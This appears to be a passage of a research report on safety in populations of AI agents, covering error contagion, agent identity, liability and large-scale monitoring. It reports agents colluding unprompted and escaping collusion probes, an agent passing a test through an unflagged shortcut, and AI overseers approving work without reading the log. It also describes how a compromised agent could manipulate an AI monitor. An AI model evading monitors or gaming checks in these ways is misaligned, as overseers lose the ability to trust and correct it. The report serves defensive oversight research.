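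The agents could usually tell good advice from bad when the researchers asked them to. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions recommended by the harmful adviser at −0.47 on average and those recommended by the helpful one at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents were able to judge the advice but trusted the adviser too readily. With only 24 tasks, the exact percentages are uncertain, but all six models did worse on average with harmful advice. GPT-4o's resistance in the debates therefore does not show that newer models are free of the problem.

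### Who writes the shared tools

Agents increasingly write the tools that other agents use. Stein examined 19,388 public MCP servers, which offered 177,436 tools. Among new servers, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, the increase that Reid and colleagues cite. Among all the servers, the share was 28%.

The signs were traces in a project's public records, such as a settings file for a coding agent or an agent listed as co-author. A single trace from a server's first month was enough to count that server. The method misses any AI help that leaves no trace, so the true share is probably higher at both dates. Some of the rise may come from developers switching to coding agents that sign their work. A trace doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote or whether a person reviewed it.

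AI authorship of shared dependencies matters for two reasons. First, agents can produce tools faster than people can review them. The number of public tools grew 36-fold in 13 months. Second, different tools may contain the same mistake if the same coding agent wrote them. Claude accounted for 69% of the servers with signs of AI authorship, so an agent that switched from one server to another might encounter the same flaw. Stein did not test the servers' security, so the study does not show that AI-written servers are less safe than others.

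The number of servers is also a poor guide to how many agents depend on each one. Servers published by established companies offered only 5% of the tools but accounted for about 58% of recorded downloads. A flaw in one of these could reach far more agents than flaws in hundreds of obscure servers.

### Which factor each defence reduces

The factors of R multiply, so cutting any one of them by a given percentage cuts R by the same percentage. The table uses the earlier example, in which R is 2.

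| Factor | Change that lowers R to 0.8 | Defences | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per hour | From 20 to 8 | Approved channels, limits on whom an agent may contact | Blocks useful exchanges too |
| Chance of transmission | From 2% to 0.8% | Fixed forms for messages, filters, rephrasing, independent checks on advice | A plausible error can still get through |
| Hours before detection | From 5 to 2 | Checks between stages, records of where data came from, rapid withdrawal of bad tools | Someone must have the authority to act |

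Modest improvements can be enough when combined. Cutting each factor by 21% brings R just below 1, while cutting only one by 21% leaves it at about 1.6.

Some defences against attacks don't stop errors from spreading. Having another model rephrase each message can disrupt a hostile instruction that relies on particular wording, but it leaves false claims in place, such as the claim that an invented mailing list exists. Digital signatures let an agent check who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it since, but they don't catch the publisher's own mistakes.

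Robinson and colleagues tested two ways to make agents less trusting. One was a warning in the prompt that advice might be manipulative. The other was a program that queried the model separately about what the advice recommended, how good that action was, and what the model would do without advice.

| Defence | Success with harmful advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
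| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Separate questions | 67% | 74% |

The warning removed a little under half of the damage from harmful advice, and the separate questions removed about 90%. If the chance of transmission fell by the same proportions, an R of 2 would drop to 1.1 with the warning and 0.2 with the questions. These estimates are rough because the experiment measured whether an agent followed advice, not whether it passed the advice on.

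The stronger defence also discarded most of the benefit of good advice. Agents using it succeeded 74% of the time with a helpful adviser, hardly more than the 71% they managed alone. The program's own formula helps to explain this. If trust in the adviser starts at 0.5 and the model rates the recommended action at v, trust after the first piece of advice is

0.5 + v|v|/4

The program overrides the agent's own choice only if trust exceeds the agent's estimated success rate without help, which averaged about 0.7. A typical piece of helpful advice, with a rating of v = 0.54, raises trust to only 0.57. It would need a rating of about 0.9 to override the agent's choice. Trust can build up over a series of decisions, but in two of the three types of task the agent made only one decision.

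Faster detection works against both errors and attacks, and it limits the first wave from a tampered tool as well as later transmission. Reid and colleagues recommend checking work at each handover and labelling data with its origin, so that investigators can trace a problem to its source. A circuit breaker can then act faster than a person. In AI Village, a label showing that an agent had created the mailing-list file without any source might have saved four days of searching.

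Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do once compromised, but lowers R only if it also limits the agent's ability to reach other agents. The harm a compromised agent can do is probably growing. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in Stein's data between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in the last 13 months of that period.

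## Identity, records and tracing harm to a responsible party

Isolating an agent stops it from doing more harm but does not compensate anyone the agent has already harmed. The victim still needs to know which company to hold responsible, and when several companies' agents took part, no single company has all the evidence.

### A purchase that passes through four agents

In a hypothetical case, a school caterer needs 400 nut-free cereal bars. The kitchen manager tells the caterer's menu agent, which passes the order to the caterer's purchasing agent. The purchasing agent hires a sourcing company's agent, which buys from a wholesaler's sales agent. The usual bars have sold out, so the sales agent offers a substitute. It contains traces of almond, and a child has an allergic reaction.

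The menu agent may have left out the word "nut-free", the sourcing agent may have ignored it, or the wholesaler's product data may have been wrong. Investigators need these records to tell the possibilities apart:

| Step | What the records must contain | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Manager instructs menu agent | The manager's exact words | Caterer |
| Menu agent instructs purchasing agent | The message, the spending limit and any conditions | Caterer |
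| Purchasing agent hires sourcing agent | The same, plus proof of which company runs each agent | Caterer and sourcing company |
| Sourcing agent orders from sales agent | The order, the offer of a substitute and the acceptance | Sourcing company and wholesaler |
| Sales agent looks up the substitute | The product data at that moment, and who entered it | Wholesaler |

All the records also need a common order number. Otherwise investigators have to match entries from three companies by time and price.

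Even a complete set of messages doesn't prove which one changed the outcome. To test that, investigators can use Tran and Yu's approach and rerun an agent's decision with one input changed, provided that its company kept the prompt, the tool results and the exact version of the model. Nobody can run the test if the model's developer has since withdrawn that version. Investigators need many reruns because a model's answers vary. Suppose the sourcing agent accepts the substitute in 90 of 100 reruns with the original offer, but in only 5 of 100 when the offer mentions almond traces. Then the agent probably accepted the substitute because the warning was missing.

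### Identifiers and the legal person behind them

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action, such as a purchase, to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues worked out what such an ID could contain. Their ID identifies an instance, roughly one user's session with an AI system. Two instances of the same system can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them.

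The ID has a unique identifier, like an aircraft's tail number, and a set of attributes. Chan and colleagues suggest including a description of the system, its past incidents, and links to any instances that created it or that it created. They give the example of an agent that starts several others, perhaps with different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. If the phone company records each caller's ID, police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Police might also be able to do this without IDs by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly. A user can also break the link by copying the inputs into a new session by hand.

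An ID is useful to strangers only if they can check it. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can deal with the first two attacks, but the third requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends. A genuine ID may still contain errors, for example if its information is out of date. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system description.

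Agents are not legal persons, so someone harmed by an agent can't sue it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore propose identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. A licence plate works similarly, since anyone can read the number but the registry holds the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could keep the names and disclose them when victims need them to sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the link between an agent and a person or company "thin identity" and argues that without it nobody can even ask whether a human acted wrongfully.

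### Permissions that can only shrink

Investigators also need to know what each agent had permission to do. In a well-designed chain, an agent can pass on only permissions that it has itself. If P₁ is everything the first agent may do and R is what it tries to grant to a second agent, the second agent receives only the overlap:

P₂ = P₁ ∩ R

Suppose the caterer lets its purchasing agent spend up to €300 on food by Friday. The purchasing agent then lets the sourcing agent spend up to €280 by Thursday. If the sourcing agent tries to authorise a €500 charge, the payment service allows no more than €280.

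This rule limits each agent's spending but not the total. The sourcing agent could give three other agents permission to spend €280 each, so the payment service also has to keep a running total for the whole chain. The rule also doesn't enforce a condition such as "nut-free" unless software checks the product's data against it before the payment goes through.

A principal must also be able to revoke a permission along with every permission that agents derived from it. One way is to make permissions expire quickly. If each lasts ten minutes, a stolen permission works for at most ten minutes after the issuer stops renewing it. However, agents then stop working whenever the issuer's service is down. Revocation also can't recall an order that a supplier has already shipped.

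### What exists in late 2026

Many users give an agent their own password. NIST, the US standards institute, warned in *Back to the Future* (August 2026) that the service then can't tell whether the user or the agent acted. Other agents use long-lived access keys that work for anyone who copies them. A newer method ties an access token to a secret key, so a thief needs both. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

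Much of the technology for identifying agents inside a company and limiting their permissions already exists. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives programs identities that other programs can check. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry permissions along a chain of people and agents and help ensure that those permissions shrink at each step. Consumers' agents are harder to verify because a shop has little control over how they identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as early.

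Standards specific to agents are unfinished. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) offers draft guidance on applying existing standards to agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version by September. That version is also a draft and can still change or lapse.

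NIST's project began with a February 2026 concept paper that asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). One response, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) from the digital identity software company SpruceID, recommended recording each agent's owner, its permitted capabilities and the chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. NIST is still taking comments on the project's scope. *Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that the project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest to trace in an open population.

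Companies are selling products in the meantime. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls on an agent's identity and authority with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the biometrics firm iProov are working on ways to verify agents and obtain human approval (McConvey, 2026, *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*). These efforts don't form a common system. The intelligence official Doug Cossa said that even the US government has no unified way to identify agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*).

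### A log that reveals later changes

After the child's reaction, any of the three companies might be tempted to edit its records. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. Changing a single letter produces a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible.

1. The company writes the first entry and computes its hash.
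2. It adds that hash to the second entry and computes a hash of the two together.
3. It repeats this for every later entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.

If E is an entry and H is the hash function, the n-th hash is

hₙ = H(Eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

In a toy version, each hash is the last three digits of the sum of the new amount and seven times the previous hash, starting from zero. The caterer approves €300, its agent passes on €280, and the order costs €265. Someone later changes the first entry to €500.

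| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | €300 | 300 | 500 |
| Permission passed on | €280 | 380 | 780 |
| Order | €265 | 925 | 725 |

The last hash no longer matches, even though nobody touched the last entry. (Anyone could cheat this toy function, but not a modern hash function.)

The company could still rewrite its whole log and recompute every hash. To prevent this, it has to regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, such as its trading partner or an auditor. That party can then prove that nobody has changed the earlier entries since it received the hash. Entries written after the last shared hash are not protected.

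The log does not prove that an entry was true when the company wrote it. If the sales agent falsely recorded the bars as nut-free, the log preserves the false claim. It also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *How to Count AIs* describes hypothetical logs in which an intruding agent calls itself "Claude 6.1-Agent", which would not prove that Anthropic had told it to break in. A digital signature would show whose key signed a message, though a thief could have used the key. Comparing two companies' logs helps more, because a mismatch between their copies of a message can expose a false account.

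### Reputation and fake identities

A buyer's agent would rather avoid a careless supplier than trace the harm afterwards. Reputation scores are meant to help with this. A simple score for a seller with g good ratings and b bad ones is

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

A new seller starts with a score of 0.5. An honest seller with 45 good ratings and 5 bad ones scores 0.88, and a dishonest seller with 5 good ratings and 45 bad ones scores 0.12.

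In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent agents. If the dishonest seller creates 400 fake buyers that each leave a good rating, its score rises to 0.90, above the honest seller's. It could also abandon its name and start again with a score of 0.5. Chan and colleagues cite a US case in which one person took millions of dollars from Spotify by streaming computer-generated music through fake accounts. Agents make Sybil attacks easier because they take little effort to create, as the mass registrations on Moltbook showed.

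Agents can raise each other's scores without fake identities. If the agents of 20 real companies all rate each other highly, each one gets 19 good ratings and a score of 0.95 without serving any outside customers.

An operator can accept ratings only from paying buyers. At a fee of €0.50 per sale, the 400 fake ratings would cost €200, which deters the attack only if the seller expects to gain less than that. Requiring a forfeitable deposit for each new agent raises the cost further. Binding agents to legal persons lets the operator count each principal once, which defeats the fake buyers but not the 20 companies. The operator could weaken the companies' ring by giving more weight to raters that trusted outsiders rate well. But honest newcomers also lack such ratings, so their opinions would count for little.

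A high score may also be outdated. If an agent's owner replaces the model behind it, the old ratings are weak evidence about the new model. Chan and colleagues suggest giving a system a new identifier after further training, with a link to the original.

Certificates from an expert avoid the problem of fake raters, but they are only reliable if the expert checks what it certifies. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues cites evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because less trustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal.

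### What identification costs

An ID that follows an agent from shop to shop can work like a tracking cookie and reveal its user's habits. If an intermediary keeps names in a database, a hacker could steal them and a government could demand them. Whistleblowers in particular may need an agent that nobody can trace. A stolen ID also creates false evidence against its owner, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to rely on IDs alone.

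ID requirements could exclude individuals and small developers. A large AI company can automatically issue an ID to every agent it runs, but someone who runs OpenClaw with an open model on a home computer has no company to vouch for the agent. A small developer may not be able to afford certification. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates that websites use for secure connections.

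**Dependence on the issuer.** If most services require an ID from the same issuer, that issuer can shut an agent out of all of them by revoking its ID. The risk is greater when the issuer also runs a marketplace or sells its own agents, because it has a conflict of interest, as Tencent does with WeChat.

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, possibly at a slower rate. That seems a sensible balance for most purchases, though shops and AI companies already disagree about whether agents must identify themselves.

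### Who pays when no single agent caused the harm

Now suppose the records are complete and no agent made an obvious mistake. The manager asked for "nut-free" bars. The closest option on the sourcing company's order form was "no nuts in ingredients", so the purchasing agent chose it. The wholesaler's agent supplied bars that fit this description but were made on a machine that also processes almonds. The label disclosed possible traces of almonds, but none of the agents had a reason to check it.

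Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this the "problem of many hands": when many parties contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them accountable. There are several views on who should pay:

| Position | Who compensates the child | Main argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Any company that failed to take reasonable care | Companies gain from being careful | The child gets nothing if all were careful enough |
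| Responsibility for one's agent | The company whose agent acted, as an employer answers for staff | A company can't blame its software | An employer normally pays only if an employee did something wrong |
| Product liability | The maker of a defective product, however careful it was | The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness | Every product may have worked as designed |
| Common fund | All companies in the marketplace, through a levy or insurance | The victim gets paid even if nobody can find the cause | Careful companies pay for careless ones |

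The second position has some support in practice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. That case involved one chatbot and one company, whereas with the cereal bars, three companies could each point to an agent that had done what it was supposed to.

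The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries to people, so it could help the child, but it doesn't cover a company's purely financial losses, such as a caterer's overpayment. The child's lawyers would still have to show that some product was defective, and the order form is probably their best candidate.

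The EU's AI Act offers less help. It regulates how companies build and use AI, but does not itself award damages to victims. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act relies too heavily on AI providers passing information to the companies that use their systems, which doesn't solve the problem of many hands. Most of the Act's duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, which leaves out many agents. The EU has delayed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

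If a court finds several companies responsible, it also has to decide how much the victim can claim from each. Suppose it awards the child €90,000 and holds the three companies equally responsible, but the sourcing company is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own third, the child receives €60,000. Under joint and several liability, the child can claim the full amount from any of them, and the two solvent companies end up paying €45,000 each. This protects victims, but it gives large companies a reason not to deal with small ones that might go bankrupt.

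Courts can also shift the burden of proof to defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't show which of them had hit him. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. A similar rule for agents would encourage good records, because a company could use a reliable log to clear itself. But both hunters had been careless, so the case is little help to a victim when nobody was careless.

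A marketplace operator may be the only party able to notice that "nut-free" means different things on different companies' forms. Making the operator liable would give it a reason to fix the mismatch, but also a reason to admit only large, well-insured sellers.

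## Monitoring a whole population with limited human attention

In the cereal-bar case, the marketplace operator was best placed to notice the mismatch between the companies' order forms. But a busy operator may handle a million interactions a day, and its staff can read only a tiny share of them.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that employers can rarely monitor everything their workers do, because doing so costs too much or requires the skills they hired those workers for. Overseers of AI agents have a similar problem, made harder by the speed and volume of the agents' actions.

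### Who can see what

| Party | What it can normally see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own agents' instructions, tool use and messages | Other companies' instructions, and exchanges between their agents |
| Operator | Every interaction on its own platform | Agents' instructions, and what they do elsewhere |
| Model provider | Requests to its own model, from many customers | Agents that run on other models |
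| Regulator | What companies report or hand over | Anything that nobody reports |

Suppose a hostile message reaches one agent at each of 500 companies. Each company sees one odd message that looks like spam, while the operator sees 500 near-identical messages in one afternoon. If 200 of the agents run on the same provider's model, that provider receives 200 copies, though its privacy commitments may stop it from scanning them. An agent that runs on an open model on its owner's computer sends no traffic to any provider.

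Collusion on prices is partly visible to customers and regulators, who can see posted prices. The operator can also see sealed bids, private messages on the platform and how quickly each seller reacted to the others, which no one else can. But even the operator doesn't know the sellers' costs or what they told their agents to do.

An operator also sees only what happens on its own platform. DSEWiki's moderator could see the flood of edits from OpenAI's agents, but not the research questions the agents were trying to answer. And an operator that gains from high prices has little reason to report them.

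Combining the different views would help, but companies rarely do it. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every step would be impractically expensive, and other companies would hold much of the data and not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for recording which model an agent used, which tools it called and what data it read, with privacy protections built in from the start.

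Tools for overseeing whole populations are at an early stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists research the foundation would like to fund, including how to detect collusion from partial data and how to display a population so that its overseers can understand it.

### Signs of trouble in a group

Some warning signs appear only when someone looks at many agents together.

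| Signal | Possible problem | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prices that barely move or bunch together | Collusion | Stable costs, or sellers that use the same model |
| Many agents acting at the same moment | A rush on one supplier, or one party behind many accounts | Agents scheduled to start on the hour |
| A sudden change in who contacts whom | Contagion, or a ring of fake raters | A popular new tool or supplier |
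| Rapid growth in volume | An outbreak, spam or a feedback loop | A seasonal sale |

Price signals have been used the longest, though to monitor human companies. Idowu and colleagues describe how electricity regulators look for prices that bunch together and for generators that hold back capacity at the same time. In public tenders, machine-learning programs look for suspicious patterns in the bids, such as companies taking turns to win. Some of these programs have also worked well outside the country where they were trained, and others give useful results even when only some bidders collude. Investigators treat a flag as a reason for an audit, not as proof.

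Synchronised actions can be extremely unlikely by chance. If 1,000 agents each place one order a day at a random time, they place an average of 0.7 orders a minute, and ten or more orders in the same minute would occur about once in 500 years. But many real agents start on a schedule rather than at random times, so an operator needs to compare 9:00 today with 9:00 on other days.

No published study appears to give false-alarm rates for any of these four signals in a live population of language-model agents. These rates are hard to measure partly because nobody has a reliable list of the true cases. On Moltbook, for instance, Li had no record of who had really written each post.

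Researchers have also measured error rates for probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity as it runs and estimate whether, for example, the model is colluding. The marketplace operator normally can't use probes because it has no access to the internals of other companies' models.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on groups of agents that were told to collude. Such detectors are often scored by AUROC, the chance that a random collusive case gets a higher reading than a random honest one. Rose and colleagues warn that this score doesn't measure how a probe performs at the low false-alarm rates that real use requires. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.9, and its readings for honest and collusive cases follow bell curves of equal width. It catches 30% of collusive cases if the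 threshold allows 1% false alarms, and 10% if the threshold allows 0.1%.

The probes did worse on collusion that nobody had asked for. In an experiment where agents judged each other's work over ten rounds, three of the probes did no better than chance and another gave a weak signal. Reading what the agents wrote was hardly more useful. Another model found a stated intention to collude in only two of the 229 episodes with collusion. Rose and colleagues caution that some of the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

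A detector also has to distinguish collusion from behaviour that merely looks like it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes honest groups that resemble colluders, such as agents that coordinate legitimately in a private channel and agents that are instructed to collude but refuse. It sets the alarm threshold so that at most 1% of honest episodes trigger it, or 0.1% where it has enough honest episodes to measure that rate. To be 95% confident that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 honest episodes without an alarm.

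Combining several readings can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a monitor flags colluding groups in 30% of rounds and honest ones in 1%. If it raises an alarm only when it flags a group in at least three of ten rounds, it catches 62% of colluding groups and raises a false alarm on about one honest group in 8,800. These figures assume that errors are independent across rounds. An honest group with a legitimate private channel might look suspicious in every round, so observing more rounds would not clear it.

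### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of a platform's million daily interactions are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of these and gives a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones:

- Real alarms: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Total: 10,089

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the monitor correctly clears 99% of harmless interactions. If one person can review 200 alarms a day, the operator needs about 50 reviewers, and the monitor still misses ten harmful interactions. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful interactions, the operator would still need about 50 reviewers. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of harmless interactions would reduce the total to 1,090 alarms, which about five people could review.

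A reviewer who handles 200 alarms in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is very little for an exchange between several agents. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) cite a test of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. The agents exchanged 90 messages when asked which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If every alarm came with a log that long, the operator would need about 630 reviewers.

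### Checking in stages and at random

Operators can save money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this method to cut the extra computing needed for its misuse filters from 23% to about 1%.

The same method saves reviewers' time. Suppose a second monitor examines the 10,089 alarms, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 98% of the false ones. People then have 281 alarms to review, of which 81 are real, but the second monitor has wrongly dismissed nine real ones. The gain depends on the monitors making different mistakes. If the second monitor makes the same mistake as the first on half of the false alarms, about 5,000 of them remain.

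Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend monitoring risky uses more closely, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more attention than one summarising meetings. If the riskiest tenth of interactions contains 80 of the 100 harmful ones, an operator who monitors only that tenth leaves the other 20 unmonitored.

| Approach | Harmful interactions flagged for people | Alarms to review | Reviewers needed |
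|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for everything | 90 | 10,089 | 50 |
| A second monitor checks the alarms | 81 | 281 | 1–2 |
| One monitor for the riskiest tenth only | 72 | 1,071 | 5–6 |

Monitoring agents according to their individual risk has a weakness in a population, because a low-risk agent can pass problems to a high-risk one. For example, an agent that summarises meetings may pick up a hostile instruction and repeat it to an agent that approves payments. The operator therefore needs to consider both what each agent can do and which other agents it can reach.

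Research on earlier kinds of agents supports choosing carefully which agents to watch. In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000), Kaminka and Tambe studied teams whose members monitored each other for breakdowns in teamwork. A simple method in which agents watched only key teammates detected every failure without false alarms, while a more complex central method had to watch everyone and still made errors. But those agents were all on the same side. Rival companies' agents may have reasons to hide what they are doing, and an attacker who knows which agents are monitored can use the others.

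Random audits make it harder to predict what reviewers will see, but they are a poor way to find rare events. Of the roughly 990,000 interactions without an alarm, only ten are harmful. Someone who audits 1,000 of them at random each day would find a harmful one about every 100 days. Random audits work better for catching agents that misbehave repeatedly. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of its interactions, a random check of 30 has a 96% chance of finding at least one violation.

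Auditors should also sample whole transactions rather than single messages. Network engineers save money by recording, say, one in every 1,000 packets of internet traffic. If an operator kept one in 1,000 agent messages at random, it would have both the instruction and its reply for only one in a million instructions. Keeping every message from one in 1,000 transactions takes about as much storage and keeps instructions and replies together.

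Srikumar and Nguyen address the objection that limiting what agents can do is better than watching them do it. They answer that limits work against failures somebody predicted, and monitoring is for those nobody predicted. That seems right, but limits are preferable where possible, because nobody has to review an action that software blocks.

### What human reviewers need

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast they moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only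 when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. Checking the plot is much quicker than reading the agent's log, but it can't catch every error. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and mixing them up shifts every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

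Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- Knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation of its steps as well as its results.
- Control over its tools, data and permissions.
- Intervention early enough to matter.

They find that the companies building agents put most effort into ways to intervene, since a pause button or an approval request is easier to add than a clear account of what the agent has done. But users need that account to tell when to pause the agent. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and giving reviewers the time, expertise and authority to act.

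The fieldwork shows how people can miss errors but not how often they do. Its scientists also examined agents closely after each run, which is much easier than monitoring strangers' agents on a marketplace. If an expert can overlook a shortcut taken by one agent, a reviewer with 2.4 minutes and an unfamiliar log will probably overlook more.

Reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, as Passi and Singh note, because people become complacent. False alarms have a similar effect. In the example with 50 reviewers, someone who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99.1% of the time. Each reviewer would see fewer than two real cases a day, so a supervisor might not notice for weeks that one had stopped reading the alarms. Cybersecurity analysts have long had this problem. They face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% experience burnout, according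 to a figure Srikumar and Nguyen cite.

An organisation can detect rubber-stamping by adding known harmful cases to the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Without such a test, an organisation knows how many alarms its staff closed but not how well they judged them.

The order in which reviewers see alarms also matters. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2003), Wilkins, Lee and Berry built assistants for people supervising teams of humans, robots and vehicles, and used the "value of an alert" to avoid overloading the supervisors. A simple way to estimate this value is to multiply the chance that an alarm is real by the harm a reviewer could still prevent. An alarm with a 1% chance of being real and a preventable loss of €50,000 is worth €500, so it should come before one with a 50%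 chance and a preventable loss of €100, which is worth €50.

If reviewers lack the means to do the job, the organisation may still blame them when something goes wrong. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones", a term Madeleine Elish took from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

### AI that oversees AI

Given these numbers, much of the first round of checking must be automatic. Automated monitoring of agents is older than language models. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka and colleagues, 2002) describes a program that tracked a team of software agents spread across the United States about as well as human experts did. The program worked by recognising the team's plans, which is harder when agents write their own plans as they go.

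A language model can read unfamiliar logs, but it may share the blind spots of the agents it oversees. If two monitors each miss a share p of harmful cases and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of 100 harmful interactions. If their errors were independent, an average of one interaction would get past both. With the error correlations that Begin and colleagues measured on factual questions, the average would be 4.6 if the monitors came from different model families (ρ = 0.40) and 7.3 if they were copies of one model (ρ = 0.70). The figures for monitoring could be higher or lower. The same calculation applies when a monitor shares a blind spot with the agent that made the mistake.

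A compromised agent could also manipulate an AI overseer by sending it the kind of harmful advice that misled agents in Robinson and colleagues' tests. The overseer might also learn to approve work without reading the complete log, as Cahyono's agents did and as a tired human reviewer might. Both human and AI overseers have less evidence to review than before, because newer models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

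AI overseers can still be useful. An operator can choose one from a different model family than the agents, show it data that the agents can't write to, such as payment records, and have people regularly check a sample of its decisions. That sample should include cases the overseer cleared, because checking only the cases it flagged wouldn't reveal the problems it missed.

### When fewer agents are better

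The other way to save attention is to have fewer agents to watch. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, uses an economic model to ask how many agents a company should put on one team when it can't measure their work precisely. Each agent chooses how much effort to make, in the form of computing or other resources. The company sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort:

y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + noise

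The variance of the noise is G(n)σ². σ² describes how hard the work is to measure, and G(n) grows faster than the number of agents n, so measurement gets disproportionately worse in larger teams. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a reward of b for every unit of y. A higher b brings more effort, but it also makes payments depend more on luck. Ray assumes that agents dislike this, for example because a run of low payments could use up an agent's budget and shut it down, so the company has to compensate them. The best reward is

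b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²)

where q is the value of a unit of output, r is the agents' dislike of risk and c reflects the cost of effort. Suppose G(n) = n² and rcσ² = 0.01. The most profitable team then has ten agents, and b is half of q. The table shows what happens if the variance becomes four times as large.

| Situation | Agents | Best reward b | Profit (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | q/2 | 100 |
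| More noise, same team | 10 | q/5 | 40 |
| More noise, best team size | 5 | q/2 | 50 |

The best response is to halve the team and, if G(n) is a power function such as n², leave the reward unchanged. With other functions the reward changes, but by less than it would if the team size were fixed.

Ray then adds a supervisor, which may itself be an AI agent and can spend resources to reduce the noise. A better supervisor makes larger teams worthwhile. Hiring a supervisor is worthwhile when the noise is moderate. If there is little noise, a simple automatic measure is enough, and if there is a lot, motivating the supervisor costs too much.

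The model is a weak guide to most of the dangers in a population. Its agents can be lazy, but they can't collude or pass on errors. They are also identical, and they respond to rewards in a way that a language model given written instructions may not. Ray did not test the results on real agents. In an open marketplace, nobody chooses the number of agents. The practical advice is still sensible. A company that can't tell how well its team of agents is working should consider a smaller team before a new reward scheme.

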